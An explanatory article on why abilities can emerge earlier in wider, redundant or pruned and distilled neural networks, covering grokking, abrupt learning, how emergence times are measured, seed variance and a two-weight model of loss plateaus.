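# Why abilities can appear earlier in redundant or compressed neural networks

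## What "earlier", "redundant" and "compressed" mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Many of a network's abilities improve gradually during training. Others are absent for a long stretch of training, or from every network below a certain size, and then appear quickly. Machine-learning researchers call this emergence and have reported several ways to make it happen sooner.

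An ability can appear earlier when a network has more parts than the task needs but also, in other experiments, when parts are removed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed language models of five sizes through training and found that the larger ones acquired simple text-completion abilities at earlier steps on average. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that widening a network lets it discover a hidden rule from fewer examples. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network, deleted much of it, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained it again. The smaller network learned to handle unseen examples much sooner than the full one had.

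These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study measures "earlier" differently. Baherwani and colleagues count training steps, while Edelman and colleagues measure their gain in examples. Minegishi and colleagues count steps only from the start of the pruned network's retraining, which leaves out the steps that the full network took first.

### How a network trains

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token that follows. In one training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and changes all the weights together.

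A number called the seed sets a network's random starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in the seed can acquire the same ability at quite different training steps. Among the smaller models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, some never learned to continue a simple repeated sequence, while others of the same size with different seeds did.

A plateau is a stretch of training steps over which the loss hardly falls. Researchers often call the rapid fall that ends it a phase change, a term from physics that need not imply anything physical here.

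Most current language models are transformers, which consist of layers. Each layer usually has several attention heads and a block of neurons, simple units that each combine many inputs into one output. At each position in the text, an attention head draws information from the tokens up to that point, dividing a fixed total of attention among them. This division, called the attention pattern, can be nearly even or concentrated almost entirely on one or two tokens.

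The best-known example of a head with a clear job is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. Take a text that contains token A followed by token B, then other material, then A again. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

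1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of B now carries the information "A came before me".
2. When the second A arrives, the induction head in a later layer finds the position that carries this mark, which is the position of B, and raises the probability of B.

The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens, so it is a small algorithm, not a table of memorised word pairs. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form in a short window early in training, at the same time as a bump in the loss curve, in multi-layer models of every size they examined.

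### Redundant and compressed networks

A redundant network has more heads, neurons or copies of a part than the finished solution needs. For example, copying a repeated sequence takes one pair of heads, so a two-layer transformer with eight heads in each layer has fourteen to spare for that task, even if some of them serve other purposes. Redundancy differs somewhat from size, because a network can have more heads without being wider. In one set of experiments, Baherwani and colleagues kept a network's width at 128 and divided it among anywhere from one to 128 heads. A network can also contain duplicated modules, which are whole components that sit side by side and whose outputs are added together.

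A compressed network is a smaller or simpler version of another network. Pruning compresses a network by removing weights, heads or layers. A common method is to remove the weights closest to zero. In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) removed 15% of a language model's weights this way, trained the model a little more to recover the lost accuracy, and repeated these steps until they had removed up to 90% of the weights. They also used quantization, which lowers the precision of the weights, to store each weight in eight, six or four bits instead of 32.

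Distillation instead trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. At each position, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible tokens, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, but Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also allowed teachers smaller than their students in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Finally, a network can be trained under a tight size limit from the start, with no larger network involved.

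Pruning or quantizing a network that has already finished training cannot change the step at which an ability appeared. It can only preserve the ability in a smaller network. Retraining a pruned network from its initial weights, or training a student network, starts a new run in which the ability can appear at an earlier step. The research on "winning tickets", pruned subnetworks that match the full network when retrained alone, is about such new runs.

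### Emergence across sizes and within one run

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. To apply it, researchers plot the score of each finished model in a family against its scale and look for a curve that stays near chance and then rises well above it. Scale means either the number of weights (also called parameters) or the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

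One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of short arithmetic, mainly three-digit addition and subtraction. Scores for the GPT-3 family stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. In the LaMDA family, the rise came at roughly five times that scale, with 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. Wei and colleagues state that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, and they suggest that better training data might lower it. Asking whether a change to a network makes an ability appear at a smaller size only makes sense if the threshold can move.

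Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this the most used definition in the academic literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, and notes the objection that some of the jumps may be products of the scoring method. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word for cases where a system has reorganised itself so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour, whether or not the change was sudden. Most experiments on redundancy and compression use the looser sense, in which an ability was absent and then is present.

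Emergence within a single training run is a different observation. The researcher tests one model at saved points during training and plots the results against training steps. The emergence time is the step at which a stated measure of the ability first passes a stated threshold. Baherwani and colleagues define it as the point at which the model first rates the correct next token most likely.

An ability can have an emergence time in every run and still not meet Wei's definition, because models of every size eventually learn it. When a small model lacks an ability at the end of training, it may be unable to learn it, or training may have stopped too soon. In the repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some failed at smaller sizes. Every run ended at step 143,000, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failed runs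 would have succeeded with more training.

### Steps, size and computation

"Earlier" can mean after fewer training steps. Steps can be converted into tokens if the batch size is known. For the Pythia models, which Baherwani and colleagues used, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) equates 1,000 steps with roughly two billion tokens. The conversion matters when two runs use different batch sizes. Li and colleagues found that larger batches brought a model to a given loss in fewer steps, but that beyond a certain batch size they saved little actual time.

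"Earlier" can also mean at a smaller size. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes both Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, for above-chance results on a broad multi-subject exam (26 subjects for Gopher, 30 for Chinchilla). The ability appeared earlier in Chinchilla by parameter count, at a quarter of Gopher's size, but not by training computation, which the list gives as 5 × 10²³ FLOPs for both models.

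Total computation is the most demanding count because it includes everything run to get the result. For an ordinary network, it is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples processed. Edelman and colleagues also count random restarts, treating the product of model size, training iterations and restarts as a single budget. If the network was derived from a larger one, the total should also include the larger network's training.

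An invented example shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose three networks learn the same task with the same batch size. The third is a pruned version of the second, retrained after its remaining weights were reset to their initial values.

| Network | Weights | Step at which the ability appears | Weights × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| Wide | 4 million | 4,000 | 16 billion |
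| Pruned from the wide one | 0.5 million | 3,000 | 1.5 billion, plus 16 billion for the wide one |

The wide network acquires the ability in well under half as many steps as the narrow one but uses 60% more compute. To match the narrow network's compute, it would have needed to acquire the ability by step 2,500. The pruned network uses the most compute of the three, 17.5 billion, when its parent's training is included, though it does best on every measure when that training is left out.

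The order can reverse again when some seeds fail. If the narrow network succeeds with only one seed in two, each failed run also lasts 10,000 steps, and the wide network always succeeds, then the narrow network uses an average of 20 billion units of compute per success, which is more than the wide network uses.

In most of the comparisons by Li and colleagues, larger transformers reached a given quality in fewer steps and also in less time, even though each step took longer. Their widest English–French translation model was an exception, improving faster per step than the next widest but slower per hour. They preferred clock time to FLOPs because modern chips do many operations faster in parallel than in sequence, which favours wider models. A comparison in hours can therefore give a different result from one in FLOPs, and the result in hours depends on the machine.

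Busbridge and colleagues, who worked with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, concluded that distillation can beat ordinary training, up to a certain amount of computation, when a teacher already exists or will serve many students. If a teacher must be trained for just one student, ordinary training is the better use of the computation. The teacher's training also matters when judging claims about speed. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, report that students learn faster from a series of saved, half-trained versions of the teacher, but producing those versions requires training the teacher first.

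### Grokking and abrupt learning

Two kinds of sudden improvement in training are easy to confuse because both produce a flat line followed by a jump. They differ in what the network has already achieved before the jump.

Grokking is good performance on unseen examples that comes long after the network has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues named it in *Grokking* (2022). In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Accuracy on those equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half, which they had kept back, barely improved until about step 100,000 and came near to perfect only after close to a million.

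A network can reach perfect training accuracy while its training loss can still fall. A footnote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) explains that the standard loss would be zero only if the network gave the right answer a probability of exactly 1, which does not happen. It is therefore inaccurate to describe grokking, as people sometimes do, as improvement after the training loss has reached zero. Grokking is also a matter of degree. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers regard a case as more typical the longer the delay, the closer the training performance is to perfect and the sharper the final jump.

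In abrupt learning, the training loss itself is stuck and then drops. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a very small transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every step used 256 newly generated sequences, so the network had no fixed list to memorise. Its training and test losses were practically the same throughout, staying on a plateau and then falling together. Baherwani and colleagues also distinguish abrupt learning from grokking, and they classify the sudden gains of their language models as abrupt learning.

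The same task can show either form, depending on the supply of data. In sparse parity, the network receives the positions of a long row of on/off switches and must predict whether a lamp is lit. Only a few of the switches affect the lamp, and flipping any one of those reverses it. With unlimited new examples, this is a standard case of abrupt learning. Edelman and colleagues used a limited set of examples instead, and some of their training curves show grokking.

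With grokking, "earlier" can mean that a network reaches high accuracy on unseen examples after fewer training steps, or that it does so with a shorter delay after memorising the training examples. Minegishi and colleagues measure this delay by dividing the step at which accuracy on unseen examples passes a threshold (95% in their arithmetic tasks) by the step at which accuracy on the training examples does. A "grokked ticket", a subnetwork cut from a network that has already grokked and then retrained from its initial weights, passes the threshold on unseen examples in fewer steps and with a shorter delay. But heavier pruning also slowed memorisation, which lowers the ratio even if accuracy on unseen examples passes the threshold no sooner.

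## How the moment of emergence is measured, and whether the jump is real

Three measures of emergence recur in this research: the delay ratio that Minegishi and colleagues use for grokking, the length of the loss plateau, and the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) at which the correct token is the model's most likely answer. Each reduces a training curve to one number, and changing the measure or the threshold can change which of two networks appears to learn an ability first.

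### Putting a date on an ability

Baherwani and colleagues could date an ability only as precisely as the saved checkpoints allowed. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten in the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that. An ability could have arrived at any point between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so they used the midpoint as its date. Abilities that arrive at steps 40,100 and 40,900 both get the date 40,500, while abilities that arrive at steps 40,999 and 41,001 get dates 1,000 steps apart. This imprecision hardly matters for a lead of 30,000 steps, but it could account for all of a 1,000-step lead.

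The researchers used a binary search to find when each ability emerged, rather than testing every checkpoint. They tested one in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. This works only if a model keeps an ability once it has gained it, which they report checking. They used a single prompt for each task because emergence times varied slightly when they used several.

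Whether the correct token is the most likely one also depends on how probability is spread over the wrong tokens. A correct token with a probability of 30% ranks first if many tokens share the other 70%, but not if a single wrong token has 35%. A model can improve a lot before the ability emerges by this measure.

Baherwani and colleagues measured plateau length on an artificial task in which a transformer predicts the colours of a row of cells from the colours in earlier rows. They defined it as the first training step at which the loss fell below 1.3. With four colours, a model that gives each one the same probability has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the threshold is just below the loss from guessing. This measures when learning starts, so a network could leave the plateau first and still be the last to do the task well.

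The grokking ratio is t_gen/t_mem, where t_gen is the training step at which a network handles unseen examples and t_mem is the step at which it has memorised its training examples. The ratio doesn't show how long either took, since 1,000 divided by 100 and 100,000 divided by 10,000 both give 10. It also changes when only memorisation changes, as can happen with heavy pruning. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which treats the two timescales separately, cites a finding that larger models memorise faster. Suppose a larger network memorises its training examples at step 500 and a smaller one at step 1,000, and both handle unseen examples at step 10,000. The ratio is 20 for the larger network and 10 for the smaller one, although both gained the ability at the same step.

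All three measures need a threshold, and few researchers report how changing it affects their results. Billa (2026) does so in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, a study of transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, trained on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. Billa dated an ability to the first step at which accuracy rose above 10% and stayed there for at least five checkpoints in a row, which filters out lucky scores. Raising the threshold to 50% moved the dates by less than 15% on the harder tasks. That is small compared with the gap in modular arithmetic, which the smallest model learned at step 16,000 and the largest at step 4,500. But the models with 7.4 million and 25.2 million parameters learned multiplication at steps 47,500 and 44,500, so a 15% shift in one of those dates could reverse their order.

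### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many of the sudden rises seen across model sizes come from the scoring rule. They argued that larger models get steadily better at choosing each token, but the rule turns this improvement into a jump.

Their model of how this happens has three steps. The loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. The probability p of getting one token right therefore rises smoothly too, because p is e raised to the power of minus the loss. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and the chance of getting each one right does not depend on the others, then the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

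| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A researcher who scores whole answers sees accuracy rise from 11% to 60%, while one who counts wrong tokens sees the average number per answer fall from two to one to a half, without a sudden change. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but found that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

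Small test sets add to the effect. A model that gets half of all tokens right would produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would most probably score zero and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With whole-answer scoring, the ability appeared suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to correct the model's answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance under whole-answer scoring.

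"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. Exact match requires the whole answer to be right, and the multiple-choice rule gives a point only if the model rates the correct option most likely. Replacing the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, removed the jumps for the LaMDA models.

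In its most telling experiment, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" produced an emergent ability on purpose. The experiment trained image networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small pictures. The average error fell smoothly with size, but counting only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cut-off made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the emergent abilities reported up to then may well be products of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Their evidence comes from finished models of different sizes, whereas much of the research on redundant networks follows one model through training. The same arithmetic applies there, with training steps in place of parameters.

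### A small lead can look like an earlier jump

Take two invented networks that learn to write a ten-token answer. The wide one is slightly ahead throughout, and both improve smoothly.

| Step | Narrow, per token | Wide, per token | Narrow, whole answer | Wide, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 55% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 70% | 75% | 3% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 90% | 20% | 35% |
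| 40,000 | 93% | 95% | 48% | 60% |
| 50,000 | 96% | 97% | 66% | 74% |

If emergence means getting half of all answers completely right, the wide network reached it at the 40,000-step checkpoint and the narrow one at 50,000. On a plot of whole-answer accuracy, both networks stay flat and then rise, the wide one 10,000 steps earlier. The wide network's per-token accuracy was never more than five percentage points higher than the narrow one's, and at step 40,000 it was two points higher.

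Part of the 10,000-step lead comes from the wide spacing of the checkpoints. Getting half of the answers right requires 93.3% accuracy per token. If accuracy rises linearly between checkpoints, the wide network reaches that level around step 36,600 and the narrow one around step 41,000, a lead of about 4,400 steps.

That lead is real, however. A threshold of 50% for whole answers and a threshold of 93.3% per token mark the same moment, so the scoring rule cannot have changed which network got there first. What it changed is the apparent size and nature of the difference, since nothing in the per-token figures suggests that the wide network suddenly acquired something that the narrow one lacked. (The equivalence assumes that both networks spread their mistakes in the same way. One that concentrates them in a few answers gets more whole answers right at the same per-token accuracy.)

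### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Berti and colleagues dispute one of the tools that Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench, an "emergence score" that divides the total rise in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. Berti and colleagues point out that this is below the cut-off for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the 92% figure, because that came from hand-assigned labels.

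A more direct reply is to use smooth scoring and see whether the jump remains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this by plotting partly trained models' results on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams that cover many subjects, against their training loss. Accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that the probability of the correct token rose abruptly in their Pythia runs.

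Most plots of ability against size have one model at each size. If training at a given size sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, such a plot can show a jump just because one run failed and the run at the next size up succeeded. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained many copies of each model with different seeds.

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied addition. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using markers for digit positions, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds. The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. In models with at least two attention heads per layer, or at least three layers, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between.

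The most common result then jumped from low to high at a larger size. Over the same range, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers. The point of emergence could therefore be defined as either the size at which some seeds first succeed or the larger size at which most of them do. A change to the network that makes success more likely will lower the second size without necessarily lowering the first.

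To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all answers. The two groups remained. This score is continuous, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument requires, but it still depends entirely on the worst token in each answer.

They found similar splits in two other settings. In one, they took Qwen2.5 models with half a billion and 1.5 billion parameters, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

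- With 5% MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero.
- With 10%, some of the smaller models stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more, 25% being the result of guessing. The larger models all scored around that level or above it.
- With more than 20%, all 80 of the smaller models scored around 25% or above.

The loss on the correct answers also split at 10%, and a statistical test for two groups gave p < 0.001. The models near zero failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so much of what emerged was the ability to use the format rather than the knowledge. The runs also shared most of their starting weights, so they are a proxy for training from scratch.

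The other setting was English grammar. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler rule based on word order. They then used test sentences to find out which rule each model had learned. With 80 seeds and 90% of the sentences favouring the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero, but the loss during ordinary training varied smoothly across seeds and formed a single group.

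These results show that some abilities really are close to all-or-nothing in a finished model. But Zhao and colleagues compared results at the end of training, so their comparison doesn't show that a model acquires these abilities suddenly. A run in the successful group could have improved gradually.

### Jumps inside a smooth curve

Averaging can also hide a jump. If a model learns 100 small skills, each within a few steps but at different times, the average loss falls almost smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such jumps.

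POLCA tracks the loss on each training example instead of the average, and it divides each change in that loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. A network's weights can move in as many independent directions as there are weights, so POLCA keeps only the few dozen in which the loss surface curves most sharply. It then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. Ideally, the examples in each group depend on the same skill.

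Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the digits in any group involved carrying, so no group isolated that skill. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in one group involved carrying. The average loss had levelled off by about step 1,000. Of the groups found by POLCA, 36% had their main turning point after that, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

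In a 40-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels partly by hand.

The result is weaker than the word "breakthrough" suggests. Their definition picks out the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has one. The total loss on the carried digits also remained fairly smooth, so a user testing the model on those sums might see no jump. The experiment does show that a smooth overall curve is poor evidence of gradual learning. If a redundant network has a slightly lower average loss than a narrow one, it may be a little better at everything, or it may have acquired a few skills that the narrow network still lacks.

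### Seeds that never succeed

Whether an ability appears can depend on the seed, so a comparison of emergence times must account for runs in which it never appeared. Leaving those runs out and averaging the rest is the simplest treatment, but it favours whichever network fails more often.

Suppose a researcher trains ten narrow and ten wide networks for 100,000 steps each. Four of the narrow networks acquire the ability, at steps 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, and six never do. All ten wide networks acquire it, at steps 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 45,000, 50,000, 60,000, 70,000 and 80,000. By step 50,000, seven wide networks have the ability, compared with four narrow ones. But averaging only the successful runs makes the narrow networks look faster, at 35,000 steps compared with 45,500, because the average includes the slow wide networks and leaves out the six narrow networks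 that never acquired the ability.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived for at least the length of the trial. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with this, calls such records censored and keeps them in the calculation. A failed training run is also a censored record, because it shows only that the emergence time lies beyond the last step.

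The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs still without the ability at each step. When all runs have the same length, as in the example, this is a simple count. Half of the wide networks have the ability by step 40,000. Fewer than half of the narrow networks gain it within 100,000 steps, so their median emergence time is "more than 100,000 steps". A researcher who prefers an average can count each failure as 100,000 steps and state this in the report. The average is then 74,000 steps for the narrow networks and 45,500 for the wide ones.

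The curve is more useful when runs stop at different points. Suppose two of the failed narrow runs had ended at step 25,000 because of a computer fault. At each success, the researcher multiplies the share still without the ability by the proportion of the remaining runs that did not succeed at that step:

9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 ≈ 0.51

The two interrupted runs count in the first fraction and then leave the calculation. An estimated 49% of narrow networks would have the ability by step 50,000. A count of four out of ten would treat the interrupted runs as failures, though nobody saw them fail. The method assumes that the interruptions had nothing to do with progress. If the researcher had stopped those runs because they looked stuck, 49% would be too high.

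Leaving out the failed seeds makes the smaller Pythia models look faster on average than they are, so the larger models' true advantage would be greater than it appears. In other experiments, the same bias could create an apparent advantage where none exists.

Average accuracy over all runs can also mislead. In a counting task with 250 seeds at each model size, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which larger models had lower average accuracy, even though the average over successful runs kept rising. The larger models succeeded less often but were more accurate when they did, and neither average shows both facts.

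### Changes inside the network before the jump

An ability may show up in test results only after the network has been changing internally for some time. In that case the emergence time marks the end of that change, so a network that seems to learn earlier may have started changing earlier or changed faster.

Billa looked for such changes in the transformers trained on eight tasks. One measure, RankMe, estimates how many independent directions the activity in the last layer uses when the model processes 200 examples of a task. If the activity is spread evenly over five directions, RankMe is 5. For every task, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 training steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at all five model sizes.

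For the four tasks that took more than 1,000 steps to learn, RankMe usually changed before accuracy did, in 100% of cases in the two smallest models and 75% in the next two sizes. Over all eight tasks, the median lead in the smallest model was about 700 steps. Measures based on the shape of the loss surface did worse. The local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex that surface is around the current weights, did not change before accuracy in any of 24 cases.

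A signal that appears before an ability does not necessarily predict when the ability will appear. Early values of RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones, but the task descriptions alone are enough to do that. Among pairs of easy tasks, the order based on these values was right only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Some pairs of tasks changed order between model sizes, and the early values predicted the direction of the change in 26% of these cases.

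The lead also did not carry over to ordinary language models. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, RankMe changed after performance did, and in the one with 410 million the results were mixed. Billa attributes this to a difference in testing. The small transformers were tested on the same kind of input they had trained on, while the Pythia models were tested on short sets of specially written prompts. Billa also notes that the largest small transformer had only 85 million parameters, that the experiments amount to about 40 independent observations, and that none of them altered the representations to see whether the emergence time would change.

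Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, studied how neurons share information before grokking. They call two neurons redundant if both carry the same information, and synergistic if the pair carries information that neither neuron has alone. For example, in sparse parity with two switches that affect the lamp, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict the lamp at all unless you also know the other, and then you can predict it exactly. Here, "redundant" describes what neurons are doing at a given moment, whereas a redundant network is one with spare parts, which may or may not carry the same information.

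One study trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using five seeds for each setting. The researchers sorted the neurons into ten groups and searched all combinations of the groups for the most synergistic and the most redundant. At first redundancy was high and synergy low. Synergy then rose while the network still did poorly on unseen examples. With weak weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, synergy fell again before recovering, and grokking came late. With stronger decay, synergy did not dip and grokking came sooner.

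Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict whether a network will grok. They base this on seven settings, three of which led to grokking, and say that statistical tests and a wider range of models are still needed. They also extracted the most synergistic neurons and trained them alone, much as in the grokked-ticket experiments. With strong weight decay, this smaller network grokked in fewer passes through the data than the full one. But in the settings with a clear early peak, the remaining neurons did not do much worse, which makes it hard to say the synergistic ones were responsible.

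### What a fair comparison has to report

The researcher should state the measure and the threshold, and give the result for at least one other threshold. Any all-or-nothing score should be reported with a continuous one, such as the probability of the correct token or the number of wrong tokens. If the network still reaches the ability in fewer steps but the continuous curves are smooth, it learned faster without any jump. For grokking, the researcher should report t_gen and t_mem separately as well as their ratio.

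Each emergence time should come with the spacing of the checkpoints around it. Writing "between steps 40,000 and 41,000" instead of "step 40,500" avoids implying too much precision and lets readers see whether two results are too close to separate.

The number of seeds matters more than most experiments allow for. Suppose seven out of ten narrow networks succeed and all ten wide ones do. If width made no difference, all three failures would still occur at the same width about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that width helps. Zhao and colleagues needed between 80 and 250 seeds per setting to see the two groups clearly, which is practical for small transformers but takes far too much compute for large language models. With few seeds, it is better to list every emergence time, including each failure and the step at which that run ended, than to report an average.

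Researchers should also tune each network's training settings with equal care. Changing weight decay alone changed the delay considerably in experiments by Clauw and colleagues. In Billa's experiments, the two largest models trained with a third of the peak learning rate of the others, so the differences in emergence time reflect more than size. If a researcher tunes these settings for the wide network and reuses them for the narrow one, part of the wide network's measured lead comes from the tuning.

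## Why learning stalls before it jumps

Changes that make an ability appear earlier usually shorten the plateau before it, because the jump that follows takes comparatively few training steps. How to shorten a plateau depends on why the loss has stopped falling. A model with only two weights can show one cause.

### A plateau with two weights

Suppose a model has to output a number a, and its output is the product of two weights, u and v. The loss is (a − uv)²/2. Plain gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight at a speed proportional to how steeply the loss falls as that weight changes. For very small steps, this gives:

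du/dt = v(a − uv)

dv/dt = u(a − uv)

Each weight moves at a speed equal to the error multiplied by the other weight. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, even though the error is large. If u and v start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product s = uv changes at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

While s is small, it grows by a nearly constant percentage per unit of time, like money earning compound interest. As it approaches a, the error shrinks and growth tapers off. If s starts at s₀, it reaches half its target at time

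t = ln((a − s₀)/s₀) / (2a)

For a = 1, this time is about 4.6 units when s₀ = 0.0001 and 2.3 units when s₀ = 0.01. Dividing it by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, gives the approximate number of training steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, 4.6 units is about 460 steps.

The table compares these two runs with a model whose output is a single weight that starts at zero. The target is 1 in every case.

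| Time | Single weight | Product, from 0.01 | Product, from 0.0001 | Loss in the slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.0007 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.3% |

The single weight changes fastest at the start and has no plateau. In the slowest run, the product grows more than fiftyfold in the first two time units, but the loss falls by only about 1%, so the loss curve looks almost flat.

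Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved equations of this kind for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The solutions have the same long plateaus and rapid drops in error that appear in simulations of ordinary networks.

If both weights start at exactly zero, neither ever moves. This starting point is a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but not at its lowest. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, a 2026 paper, treats the first plateau of a deep network with small starting weights as the time training takes to escape a saddle.

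The plateau occurs only if both weights start small. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that training keeps the difference between u² and v² constant. If u starts at 1 and v at 0.0001, the product starts at 0.0001, as in the slowest run. But v moves quickly from the start, and the product gets halfway to its target in under 0.7 time units.

### Weak signals and rare skills

The wait depends only logarithmically on the starting value s₀. With a = 1, making s₀ ten times larger shortens the wait by about 1.15 time units. Doubling a has a greater effect, cutting the longer wait from 4.6 units to 2.5.

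*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a similar rule for grokking, in which the delay is inversely proportional to the signal's strength and grows with the logarithm of one divided by the starting value. In this theory, weight decay lengthens the delay, but Clauw and colleagues saw earlier grokking with stronger weight decay, so the theory's assumptions may not hold for the networks they trained.

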